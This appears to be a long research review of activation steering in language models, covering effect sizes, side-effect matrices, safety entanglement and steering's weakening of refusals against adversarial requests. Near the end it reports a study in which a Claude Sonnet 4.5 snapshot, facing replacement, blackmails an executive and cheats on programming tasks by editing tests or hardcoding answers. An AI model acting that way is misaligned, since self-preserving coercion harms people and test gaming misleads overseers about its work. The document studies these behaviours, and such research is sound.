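Raj measured how strongly the recipe can shift seven behaviours while keeping lost ability within a fixed limit. The behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, acceptance of correction, survival instinct, preference for short-term rewards and coordination with other AI systems. For each model, behaviour and direction of steering, Raj chose the coefficient with the largest effect among those that kept losses on three standard tests within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The tests were MMLU, the science questions of ARC-Challenge and the common-sense questions of HellaSwag. Raj took each loss at the pessimistic end of its 95% interval, then fixed the setting and tested it again on new questions.

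This produced 109 distinct settings with a nonzero coefficient. The measure of behaviour was the probability a model assigns to the matching answer when choosing between the two. On the new questions, steering moved this probability in the intended direction by 0.124 on average, with a 95% interval of 0.105 to 0.144. A shift of that size would move an evenly split model to about 62% or 38%. The average on the questions used for selection was 0.125, so choosing the best coefficient had not inflated the result.

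To find out whether any push of this size would do the same, Raj compared each steering vector with 20 vectors of each of three kinds:

- random vectors of the same length
- vectors built from the same examples after randomly swapping which answer counted as matching
- random vectors scaled until they disturbed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did

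Every kind of control vector had an average effect close to zero, at most 0.014 in any model, so the steering effect comes from the vector's direction and not from general disruption. The vectors with swapped labels were a harder test than their average suggests, as the real vector beat nearly all 20 of them at only 72.5% of the settings. One likely reason is that a swapped vector still contains some of the real direction, with a random sign, and rescaling it to full length enlarges that part.

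Keeping the model's abilities was harder than changing its behaviour. The table counts the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. With an allowance of 1 or 3 points, the remaining combinations had no nonzero coefficient that was both useful and within the allowance.

| Allowed loss | Combinations with a usable coefficient | Passed on new questions for both behaviour and ability |
|---|---|---|
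| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the 1-point allowance, 23 of the 24 settings still changed behaviour on the new questions, but only nine stayed within the allowance. Raj acknowledges that some of these failures may be noise. Suppose steering changes whether an answer is correct on 5% of 1,500 questions, with as many improvements as losses. The true loss is zero, but the lower end of the interval is about −1.1 points, so the setting fails. A developer who wants to guarantee a loss below 1 point needs much larger tests.

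Settings that passed the three tests could still damage other skills. At the 3-point allowance, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 points on average. However, the test had only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary encyclopaedia text, and the damage grew with the relative strength η (rank correlation 0.82).

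The effect also weakened when the topic of the questions changed. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and tested them on political questions, and also did the reverse. The typical setting that had worked on the original topic kept slightly under half of its effect on the new one.

In free text, the results varied by behaviour. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored replies to 24 prompts for each behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4, where a higher score means more of the behaviour.

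| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Changing the vector's strength could both raise and lower sycophancy, so a single number worked as a control for that behaviour. For hallucination, adding and subtracting the vector both raised the score, so a developer who subtracted it to make a model more truthful would have made it slightly less so. That change is small and was measured on fewer than 100 prompts. Nobody checked the judge's scores against human ones.

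The scores also leave out the worst failures, which were steered replies that had not ended even at the limit of 4,096 tokens. Raj removed these cases before scoring. All of them came from Llama 3.1, on seven of its 24 refusal prompts when steering pushed away from refusal and on five of its 24 hallucination prompts when steering pushed towards hallucination.

### Prompts and behaviours that resist steering

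An average gain can hide prompts on which steering has the opposite effect. Suppose activations have two dimensions. On half of the prompts, the activation difference between the answer that matches the behaviour and the one that opposes it is (4, 1), and on the other half it is (−2, 1). The steering vector is the average, (1, 1). Its component along (4, 1) is positive, so it pushes the first group towards the behaviour, but its component along (−2, 1) is negative, so it pushes the second group away. Raising the steering strength c makes both effects stronger.

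To measure how common this pattern is, Braun built a vector for each of the 36 behaviours from 250 questions and counted how many of 500 other questions moved the wrong way. Two properties of the training activations predicted the outcome. The first was directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector. The individual differences mostly pointed the same way in the behaviours that responded best, but were scattered in those that responded worst, with some perpendicular to the vector.

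The second property was how well the vector separates the activations for matching answers from those for opposed answers. Braun measured this with d′, the distance between the two averages along the vector, divided by their typical spread. If both groups follow a normal distribution and d′ is 4, about 2% of the opposed activations lie on the matching side of the midpoint. At d′ = 1, about 31% do. Higher agreement and higher separation were each associated with larger effects and fewer prompts that moved the wrong way.

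The length of the vectors may explain part of the link with effect size. Braun did not rescale them, and the behaviours that responded well also had larger activation differences, so the same coefficient changed the activations more. The share of prompts that moved the wrong way is better evidence because it depends mainly on the vector's direction.

Better training examples did not solve the problem. Braun tried seven ways of writing the contrasting prompts, with and without explicit instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Braun attributes this to some behaviours not corresponding to a single direction in the model's activations, in which case no choice of c can fix this.

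*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tested similar predictors on six newer models and 38 datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups of activations. Its overall correlation with the response to steering was 0.76, which means it accounts for about 58% of the variation. The correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 in individual models, and the ratio remained a strong predictor after the researchers controlled for differences between layers or datasets.

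They also built artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the concept. In these, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how close the steering vector came to that direction. This suggests that steering often fails because the averaging recipe finds the wrong direction. However, the evidence from the real models is only correlational, and all of it comes from multiple-choice questions. A developer can use the ratio to rule out unpromising vectors with little effort, but a high value doesn't show that the steered model still writes fluent text.

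### The safe window in code models

*Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* found largest safe coefficients between 0 and 8 for two code-writing models, and also describes what happened at higher coefficients. The table covers the larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. The control prompts should not have produced any code in the target language.

| Target language | c | Target prompts answered in it | Control prompts answered in it |
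|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Rust | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| C# | 2 | 100% | 0% |
| C# | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| PHP | 2 | 100% | 0% |
| PHP | 8 | 100% | 50% |

For C#, the result was clean at a coefficient of 2, but at 4 every control prompt produced C#. A developer who tested only the target prompts would have seen 100% at both values. At 4, the Rust vector instead stopped the model from writing Rust even when the prompt asked for it. The researchers tried only 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, so the real limits may lie anywhere between a safe value and the next one tested.

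The first row also shows that steering had little to add, since the target prompts already made the language clear and the model complied every time without steering. In a separate test, steering had to override a Python tag in the prompt. It changed the most likely next token to the target language in 9 of 45 settings, and four of those needed a coefficient of at least 4, where the output began to degrade. The researchers recommend prompting and fine-tuning as more dependable ways to change the language.

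### Steering compared with a written reminder

The comparison is closer for harmful requests. *TRACE* compares four safeguards in six settings, using three chat models and two collections of prompts. The simplest safeguard is a safety reminder in the prompt. The second adds a refusal vector to every reply. The third, conditional steering, does so only when a check on the prompt detects a certain condition.

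The fourth is the paper's own method, which acts on individual tokens. It sorts activations into 800 recurring patterns and marks a pattern as harmful if it appears in harmful replies more often than average. When a token's activation matches a harmful pattern, the method rotates it part of the way towards the nearest harmless pattern, and the strength setting controls how far. Rotation keeps the activation's length unchanged, whereas adding a perpendicular vector of equal length would make it about 41% longer.

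The table shows averages over the six settings, calculated from the published results. Attack success covers prompts that originally received a harmful reply, and the last column covers prompts that originally received a safe one.

| Safeguard | Attack success | Lowest to highest | Change in refusals on originally safe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 63% to 87% | |
| Reminder in the prompt | 43% | 18% to 59% | +2 points |
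| Refusal vector, always on | 0% | 0% to 0% | +53 points |
| Conditional refusal vector | 34% | 17% to 71% | +21 points |
| Rotation of individual tokens | 29% | 6% to 59% | +1 point |

The always-on vector stopped every attack, but the models then refused between 93% and 100% of the originally safe cases. A developer who looked only at attack success would have chosen the least useful system in the comparison. The last column is only a rough measure of over-refusal because the safe cases include harmful requests that the models had already rightly refused.

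Rotating individual tokens had the best overall balance, but its advantage over a plain reminder depended on the prompts. On the WildGuard prompts, the reminder did slightly better on Qwen3-8B, with 28.9% attack success against 30.6% for rotation, and the two tied on Llama-3.1-8B at 59.2%. On the S-Eval prompts, rotation did much better on all three models, for example 11% against 45% on Llama. The reminder also changed refusals less predictably, by −9 to +10 points.

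A reminder takes almost no resources, and developers can use it on models whose activations they can't access. But because it is text, a user can try to argue the model out of following it. Steering acts inside the network whatever the prompt contains, but it may also change other safety behaviours. The comparison includes only one strength for each steering method and one wording of the reminder, so a weaker refusal vector or a differently worded reminder might have done better.

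### A different strength for every token

Rotating individual tokens is one way to avoid steering text that doesn't need it. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, propose a gate that works with any steering method. When the method adds a vector, the steered activation becomes

h + s(h) × c × v

Like the gate on CLEAR's adapter, s(h) is a number between 0 and 1. Here, though, a simple classifier at each steered layer computes it for every token from that token's activation. The researchers train the classifier on activations from unwanted text, such as toxic sentences, and from neutral text that should stay as it is. If c is 4, a token with a gate value of 0.02 gets a push of 0.08, and one with 0.9 gets 3.6. The gate adds very little computation, about two operations for each number in the activation.

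Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that adding the gate to existing steering methods improved the trade-off between toxicity and general ability. They also report that their approach reduced toxicity more than three other methods that adapt the strength, with less loss of performance. The approach also worked on an image-generating model, where a gate can limit steering to the parts of the picture that need it.

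The gate also has weaknesses. The researchers train the classifier on the average activation of a whole text and then apply it to single tokens, because nobody has labelled which tokens make a sentence toxic. At a layer where the classifier can't separate toxic from non-toxic text, its output stays near 0.5, and every token receives about half the full push. The researchers suggest skipping layers whose classifier falls below a chosen accuracy, which adds another threshold to set.

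### Capping instead of adding

Another option is to limit how far activations may go along an axis. Let v have length 1, and let a be the position of an activation along v, which is the sum of the products of their entries. The two interventions change this position differently:

adding: a → a + c

capping: a → min(a, m)

Here m is the highest position the developer allows. Suppose ordinary replies lie between −2 and 3 along a direction for some unwanted trait, and a bad reply reaches 8. Adding −5 brings the bad reply down to 3, but it also moves an ordinary reply from 1 to −4, outside the normal range. Capping at m = 3 also brings the bad reply down to 3, but leaves the ordinary one at 1.

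If Xu and colleagues' explanation is right, capping should reduce coherence less, because it never pushes an activation past the values that ordinary replies reach along that axis. The limit m is also easier to choose than c. A developer can record the positions of many ordinary replies and set m at, say, the 99th percentile, so that the cap changes only 1% of ordinary tokens. The same procedure works for another model, although m will differ.

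These advantages follow from the arithmetic, but a developer would still have to measure how much harm a cap prevents. A cap does nothing about harmful replies whose activations lie within the normal range. It also can't help when the behaviour moves activations in a direction other than the capped one, as Braun found on many prompts for the behaviours that resisted steering.

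## What steering does to other hazards

A steering vector alters the input to every later layer, so it can change behaviours the developer did not intend to change. Steering on power-seeking made Qwen-14B easier to trick into giving harmful answers, and preventative steering against hallucination changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. Researchers measure how common these off-target effects are by steering a model for one behaviour and scoring many others.

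### How one vector reaches several behaviours

Developers usually build a steering vector as the average difference between two sets of activations, so it contains everything that consistently differs between the sets. Suppose a developer wants shorter replies and builds the vector from short and long answers to the same questions, but the long answers also contain more safety warnings. If one axis of the activations tracks length and another tracks warnings, the averages might be (−4, −1) for the short answers and (2, 2) for the long ones. The vector is then (−6, −3), and adding it removes warnings as well as shortening replies. Using more questions won't fix this, because averaging cancels only accidental differences, and the long answers have more warnings in nearly every pair.

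Better examples can remove that cause, but two others remain. A model may use one direction for two behaviours, such as agreeing with a user's opinion and complying with a user's request. In that case, no vector can change one without the other. Later layers also transform whatever the developer adds, which can give the vector a new effect.

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a vector from one narrow task can cause harmful behaviour in unrelated areas. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 programming requests, and used the average difference in activations as the vector. Because the requests were identical, the difference came only from the fine-tuning, but it included everything the fine-tuning had changed. The original model almost never gave harmful answers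 on two standard safety tests. With the vector added, it gave them in all 16 test categories, most of which are unrelated to programming. Vectors from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also raised the rate of harmful answers.

The rate rose with steering strength at first, then fell at higher strengths, where fewer answers were coherent enough to count.

### The cross-effect matrix

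A cross-effect matrix records all these influences in one table. Its entry M(i, j) is the change in behaviour j when a developer steers for behaviour i with a coefficient of 1. The rows are the behaviours steered, the columns are the behaviours measured, and the diagonal contains the intended effects. Here is an invented example with three behaviours, scored in points:

| Steered for ↓ / Measured → | Thoroughness | Stating uncertainty | Refusing harmful requests |
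|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | +1.0 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Stating uncertainty | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Refusing harmful requests | −0.5 | 0.0 | +0.9 |

The relationship between thoroughness and stating uncertainty depends on which one is steered. Steering for thoroughness makes the model state more uncertainty (+0.3), perhaps because a fuller answer has room for caveats. Steering for uncertainty makes the model less thorough (−0.4), perhaps because its answers focus on what is uncertain and leave out the rest.

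If effects grow in proportion to the coefficient c, changing c scales every effect in a row by the same factor, so the ratio between the gain and the side effect stays the same. At c = 0.5, thoroughness rises by 0.5 and refusals fall by 0.1, a ratio of 5 to 1. If the operator allows refusals to fall by at most 0.05, c can be at most 0.25, which limits the rise in thoroughness to 0.25.

Adding a second vector can change how much refusals fall for a given gain in thoroughness. With a coefficient of 0.5625 on the thoroughness vector and 0.125 on the refusal vector, thoroughness rises by 0.5625 − 0.0625 = 0.5 and refusals change by −0.1125 + 0.1125 = 0. This requires tuning two coefficients instead of one, and it works only if the combined effect of the two vectors is the sum of their separate effects.

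### Side effects among 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured a matrix of this kind for 67 behaviours in three open models. The behaviours ranged from writing concisely and using analogies to refusing borderline requests. For each behaviour, they built a vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and looked for the widest range of coefficients at which the model still wrote coherent text. They then steered at five strengths within that range, on 96 prompts covering vague requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. Another language model scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, nearly all on a scale from 1 to 4. The experiment required about 128,000 steered replies per model.

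The researchers fitted a straight line to the scores at the five strengths and reported each effect as the change in score over the whole usable range. They counted a vector as working only if it reliably changed the behaviour it targeted.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours with a working vector | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Share of pairs with a detectable side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
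| Side effects per steered behaviour | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size of a detectable side effect | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Size exceeded by the largest tenth | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Pairs that affect each other in opposite directions | 39 | 95 | 53 |

Most side effects were small on a scale three points wide, but a few were as large as an intended effect. On Gemma-3-4B, steering the model to explain its refusals more clearly raised its initiative, the habit of volunteering unrequested suggestions, by 1.09 points. The number of side effects also varied with the steering vector. On the same model, steering for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering for detection of harmful intent changed nine.

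These effects are unlikely to be noise. Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. A judge from another model family re-scored part of the data and ranked the replies almost identically (rank correlation 0.93). Human checks gave weaker support. One researcher rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and the two sets of ratings met the agreement standard set in advance for only four behaviours.

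In 18% to 26% of the pairs where each behaviour detectably affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs. The thoroughness example above is based on a real pair from Gemma-3-4B. Of the 182 opposite-sign pairs that the researchers could retest, 174 passed a stricter test that required both effects to be statistically clear.

A single trade-off, between elaborating more and answering more tersely, accounts for about 64% of the variation in the matrix in all three models. Checking how a vector changes elaboration may therefore help a developer predict its other effects, but it would miss many of them. About half of the detectable side effects stayed largely the same after the researchers removed this pattern. In the two Gemma models, the pattern accounted for 41% and 43% of the effect on the four core safety behaviours, compared with about 70% over all behaviours, so the check is less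 reliable for those behaviours.

The experiment could also miss rare failures, because the smallest average change it could typically detect was 0.10 to 0.12 points. If steering moved a dangerous behaviour from the lowest score to the highest on three of the 96 prompts, the average would rise by only 0.09, and the matrix would probably show a zero.

Steering strengths did not transfer between these models either. Even when expressed as a fraction of the typical activation length, as Raj's η is, the limits ranged from ±0.008 to ±0.06 on Gemma-3-4B, depending on the behaviour, and from ±0.3 to ±0.8 on Qwen2.5-7B.

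### What predicts a side effect

Before deployment, developers often compare the new vector with the refusal vector. If the two are nearly perpendicular, they assume that steering won't affect refusals. Ong and colleagues found no positive relationship between the vectors' similarity and the measured effect on refusals in any of the three models. Similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects overall, even when they chose the best version of the measure for each model after seeing the results.

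One reason is that the similarity of A to B equals the similarity of B to A, so it can't predict that A's effect on B is positive while B's effect on A is negative, or the reverse.

Ong and colleagues therefore treated the two behaviours differently. The steered behaviour i enters as its steering vector v(i). The measured behaviour j enters as a probe r(j), a direction that best predicts the judge's score for j from the activations of ordinary, unsteered replies at a later layer. A matrix W, also learned from unsteered replies, estimates how activations at the steered layer translate into activations at the later one. The forecast is

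M(i, j) ≈ (W v(i)) · r(j)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. A two-dimensional example shows how this allows for asymmetry. Let W leave activations unchanged, and let

v(A) = (1, 0), r(A) = (1, −1)

v(B) = (0, 1), r(B) = (1, 1)

Steering for A changes B by 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = +1, and steering for B changes A by 0 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = −1. The two steering vectors are perpendicular, so the similarity check would have predicted that steering for one hazard would not affect the other.

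This method needs between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered replies per model, against 128,000 steered ones for the full matrix. Ong and colleagues tested it on behaviours whose side effects they had withheld, using only the measured behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably (42, 37 and 46 of the 67). The rank correlation between forecast and measured side effects was 0.27 to 0.39, depending on the model and on which behaviours they withheld. Plain similarity reached 0.14 to 0.28, and measurement noise limited any method to between 0.79 and 0.91. The probes caused most of the shortfall, since the results improved little when the researchers ran the steering and gave the probes the real change in activations.

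Among the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the direction of the effect right in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases on the three models, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Its advantage over plain similarity is less certain, because similarity got 66%, 75% and 67% of its own flagged pairs right and the differences were within the margin of error. However, similarity can't make a prediction for a behaviour without a working vector, whereas the forecast needs only a probe.

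The size of an effect depended mostly on which behaviour was measured. This explained 34% to 49% of the variation, while the behaviour being steered explained 5% to 15%. Some behaviours shift no matter which behaviour the developer steers, so a list of behaviours ranked by how much they had moved under other vectors identified the largest effects better than the forecast did. Typically, between two and three of the list's top five behaviours were among the largest effects, compared with between one and two for the forecast. But the list requires a matrix that someone has already measured.

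### Entanglement between kinds of safety

Many of the 67 behaviours are matters of style, but Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) concentrated on safety in *SteeringSafety*. Their benchmark uses 18 datasets to cover nine areas, including refusal, bias, hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty and moral judgement. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B towards less hallucination and less bias. They also steered the models to refuse less, and so comply with harmful requests, to see what else changes when someone disables refusal. In each case they also measured all the other areas.

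The study compared five methods. Difference in means (DIM) finds the average difference in activations between two sets of prompts and removes that component. Affine concept editing (ACE) replaces the same component with its typical value on ordinary prompts. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) adds the average difference, as in the standard recipe. The method that the paper labels PCA adds the direction along which the activations vary most, and the one it labels LAT adds the direction along which the differences between random pairs of activations vary most.

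Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves. If a model avoids hallucination on 60% of questions and steering raises this to 80%, effectiveness is 0.5. Entanglement is the typical size of the changes in all the other scores:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

Entanglement counts improvements and losses alike, so a high value isn't always bad. It can also be low despite a large drop in one score. If one of 16 other scores falls by 76 points and the rest stay the same, entanglement is only 19 points.

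Steering worsened social behaviours, which include sycophancy and pushing particular brands, by up to 76%. Removing refusals lowered scores on common-sense moral judgement by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted agreement with political statements by between 25% towards the right and 28% towards the left, depending on the model. Reasoning ability was largely preserved.

Some side effects were beneficial. For example, removing refusals from Llama and Qwen with DIM made the models less likely to distort a user's opinion when asked to rephrase it.

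Siu and colleagues divided effectiveness by entanglement to compare combinations. A higher ratio means more of the intended change per unit of side effect.

| Steered for | Method and model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer refusals | DIM and ACE, all three models | 4.5 to 9.4 |
| Less bias | LAT, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-7B | above 7.0 |
| Less hallucination | PCA, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.71 |
| Less hallucination | ACE, Gemma-2-2B | −0.96 |

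Entanglement is never negative, so a negative ratio of effect to entanglement means steering made the target behaviour worse. A high ratio can also mislead, because an effect of 0.07 with entanglement of 0.01 gives the same ratio of 7 as an effect of 0.70 with entanglement of 0.10. LAT's good figures on bias reflect a small effect with low entanglement. The methods were best at removing refusals, which is what an attacker wants. DIM and ACE achieved more than half of the possible change on Llama and Qwen. Steering against hallucination, which a developer would want, gave modest and inconsistent results.

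The side effects also depended on the steering method. Using PCA to make Llama invent fewer unsupported facts also made it contradict a supplied text less often, while using CAA made it do so more often. The ranking of the methods was more consistent across sizes of the same model. LAT had the best ratio for bias on Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

Two safeguards reduced entanglement. By default, Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts by more than 0.1 nats of KL divergence. Without this filter, steering was at least as effective against refusals and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. Replacing the filter with conditional steering, which steers only when a prompt meets a set condition, kept the full effect on refusals and brought entanglement back near its filtered level. Conditional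 steering failed for bias, probably because the condition couldn't distinguish prompts about bias from the similar harmless prompts used to set it.

### Passing the ordinary checks

Even a broad benchmark may use the wrong test conditions. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three kinds of specificity, the property of changing only what the developer intends:

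- General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities survive.
- Control specificity means that closely related behaviours survive. A model steered against over-refusal should still refuse harmful requests.
- Robust specificity means that those related behaviours also survive unusual conditions, such as requests written to get past a model's safety training.

Of the twelve earlier methods and benchmarks that they reviewed, most had checked only the general kind or none, and none had checked robustness.

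The researchers used five methods to steer four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, aiming to reduce over-refusal. For most methods, they chose the strength that gave the largest gap between compliance with harmless requests that merely sound dangerous and compliance with harmful ones, so the tuning already took safety into account. To test robustness, they placed each of 25 known adversarial texts in front of each of 100 harmful requests, for a total of 2,500 cases. Another model judged whether the replies were safe. The table shows the results before and after steering with the average-difference vector.

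| Model | Harmless but suspicious-sounding requests answered | Safe replies to plain harmful requests | Safe replies to adversarial versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% → 58% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 52% → 86% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% → 95% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 35% → 54% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

The other methods showed the same pattern. Averaged over all 20 combinations of model and method, the share of safe replies fell by about 1 point on plain harmful requests and about 16 points on adversarial ones, where it fell in every combination. Safety on plain requests dropped by 7 to 10 points in four combinations, but most of the ordinary checks would have passed a routine review. General ability and fluency changed little, except with one method on Qwen.

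Goyal and Daumé also added examples of properly refused harmful requests when they built the vectors, but this made little difference to robustness. Partial orthogonalisation, a method designed for this problem, removes part of the true-refusal direction from the vector for false refusals. It reduced robustness by 9 to 25 points, compared with 8 to 30 for a vector taken from a linear classifier.

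To explain the losses, they plotted the activations of each kind of request in two dimensions. Harmful requests with an adversarial text in front lay close to the harmless ones. A flat plot of one layer is limited evidence, but the explanation fits the results, and simple arithmetic shows how it could work. Suppose a model refuses when an internal score is above 0:

| Request | Score before | Score after a push of −2 |
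|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Adversarial harmful | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Harmless but suspicious-sounding | 1.0 | −1.0 |

The push fixes the over-refusal, and the model still refuses every plain harmful request, but it now answers the adversarial one. Only a push between 1.0 and 1.5 would fix the over-refusal while the model still refuses the adversarial request. Tests on plain harmful requests can't locate that range, because the model refuses them at any push below 6.

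The problem extends beyond refusals. Goyal and Daumé also steered models to follow a supplied text when it contradicts what they learned in training. On Qwen, the average-difference vector raised the share of answers that matched the text from 55% to 80%, while accuracy without any text barely changed, from 42% to 40%. But when the text was on the same topic and irrelevant to the question, accuracy fell from 25% to 4%. Steering made the model rely more on any text, without teaching it when a text deserves trust.

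### Can developers forecast and manage the side effects?

Ong and colleagues argue that developers can now audit a vector before using it. Their forecast reduces the work this takes. A developer with time to test ten behaviours thoroughly can use the forecast to choose them instead of relying on intuition, and can compare several candidate vectors before running any of them. Developers who know a side effect's direction can also look for a second vector to offset it, or reject the first one. Copying the measured side effects of the most similar vector already tested gave better rank correlations than the forecast, 0.32 to 0.52, so publishing matrices of measured side effects would help everyone who steers the same model.

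A forecast can't replace the tests, though. It ranks behaviours by likely change but doesn't estimate the change in points, and a safe range depends on whether a hazard passes its limit. The tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects also contained only 18% to 23% of the largest real ones. Flagging half of all pairs raised this to between 62% and 69%, so a developer who tested only that half would still miss about a third of the largest effects.

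Hazards that nobody has listed are a harder problem. Once someone has thought of a behaviour, adding it to the list takes only a probe. But the probe learns from the unsteered model's replies, so it can't learn a behaviour that hardly ever occurs in them. The original model in the experiments of Cao and colleagues almost never gave harmful answers on the safety tests, so its replies would have supplied almost no examples of the harm that steering later produced. A new behaviour can also replace the one the developer suppressed. A model steered away from blackmail might disclose the damaging information instead, and a list drawn up to watch for threats wouldn't include disclosure.

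The conditions of a test matter as much as the list of behaviours it covers. Ong and colleagues included refusal of borderline requests among their 67 behaviours, but they note that their prompts don't measure robustness to adversarial requests. Even a developer who forecast their matrix perfectly could therefore have approved the vectors that Goyal and Daumé found to be unsafe. The developer could add adversarial requests to the prompts or tune the vector on such requests, but Goyal and Daumé caution that a setting tuned on known attacks may not work against new ones.

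## Why the same setting can help in one case and harm in another

The harm from Goyal and Daumé's vectors appeared mainly on adversarial requests. A setting can also reduce a hazard in one situation and increase it in another. This can happen when the setting affects behaviour through several mechanisms and the situation determines which one matters most.

### Two paths with opposite signs

In a causal graph, an arrow from A to B means that changing A changes B. Suppose a developer steers a model towards calm with coefficient c, and calm affects a harmful action in two ways:

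c → urgency → harmful action

c → deliberation → harmful action

Lowering a model's urgency makes desperate measures less likely, but the calmer model may also write less reasoning before it acts, which makes reckless actions more likely.

In the simplest version, every effect is proportional. One unit of calm lowers urgency by 0.6 and deliberation by 0.4. In a given situation, each unit of urgency adds u to a harm score, and each unit of deliberation subtracts w. The effect along a path is the product of its arrows, and the total effect is the sum over the paths:

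effect of one unit of calm = (−0.6)(u) + (−0.4)(−w) = −0.6u + 0.4w

| Situation | u | w | Through urgency | Through deliberation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat and deadline | 1 | 0.25 | −0.60 | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| Routine work with powerful tools | 0.2 | 1 | −0.12 | +0.40 | +0.28 |

With these invented numbers, the calm vector at a fixed strength lowers harm when w is less than 1.5u and raises it when w is greater. Nobody has measured the arrows in a real model.

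To produce a dose-response curve, a researcher sets c, lets everything downstream respond and counts the harmful actions. The curve therefore shows only the total effect of all paths in the situations tested. If the tests were split equally between the two situations above, calm would lower harm by an average of 0.11 per unit. Calm would look safe even though it makes routine work more dangerous. The average would show an increase in harm only if routine work made up more than 64% of the tests.

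Knowing the paths can also suggest a remedy. If the developer could keep deliberation constant, perhaps by requiring written reasoning before every irreversible action, the second path would disappear, and calm would lower harm by 0.60 in the first situation and 0.12 in the second.

### Calm and desperation in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The clearest measurements of such effects come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors for 171 emotions from stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about characters feeling each one. They stress that the vectors represent concepts of emotions and do not imply that the model feels anything. Like Raj's η, their steering strength is a fraction of the typical activation length, so 0.05 means a push of 5% of that length.

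In one test, an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, saved during training, plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails reveal that another AI system will soon replace Alex and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The researchers counted how often the model used the affair as blackmail.

| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "calm", +0.05 | 0% |
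| Against "calm", −0.05 | 66% |
| Towards "desperate", +0.05 | 72% |
| Against "desperate", −0.05 | 0% |

At these strengths, both vectors worked as a single control should. Transcripts from runs steered against calm also fit the urgency path, with the model panicking in capital letters and reasoning that it had to choose between blackmail and death.

The zeros don't rule out blackmail. In a related analysis, the researchers ran the model 50 times per prompt. If they did the same here, a true rate of up to about 6% would be compatible with seeing no cases. It is also unclear how many scenarios the figures cover. Sofroniew and colleagues give 22% as the rate in one particular scenario, while Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes it as the rate across a suite of similar scenarios.

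The same two vectors also controlled reward hacking. The researchers used seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could report the problem or cheat, for example by changing the tests or writing the expected answers into the code. Increasing the steering strength for "desperate" from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the cheating rate from about 5% to about 70%. The same increase for "calm" lowered it from about 65% to about 10%.

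One task was to add up a list of numbers faster than the programming language allows. The unsteered model cheated in 30% of attempts, using a shortcut that works only for evenly spaced numbers. A push of 0.05 towards "desperate" or against "calm" raised this to 100%, and an equal push in the opposite direction lowered it to 0%.

The cause of the behaviour was not always visible in the transcripts. Steering against calm left visible traces such as capitalised outbursts. With "desperate" at +0.05, the model cheated on the list task, but its reasoning read as composed, with no clear sign of emotion. A developer who looked for urgency in the text would have missed how the setting worked.

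### When the count falls but the harm does not

Some of the other emotion vectors had less regular effects. Blackmail peaked at an "angry" vector strength of about +0.025 and declined at higher strengths. At +0.1, the model revealed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as a threat. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude from the transcripts that extreme anger disrupted planning.

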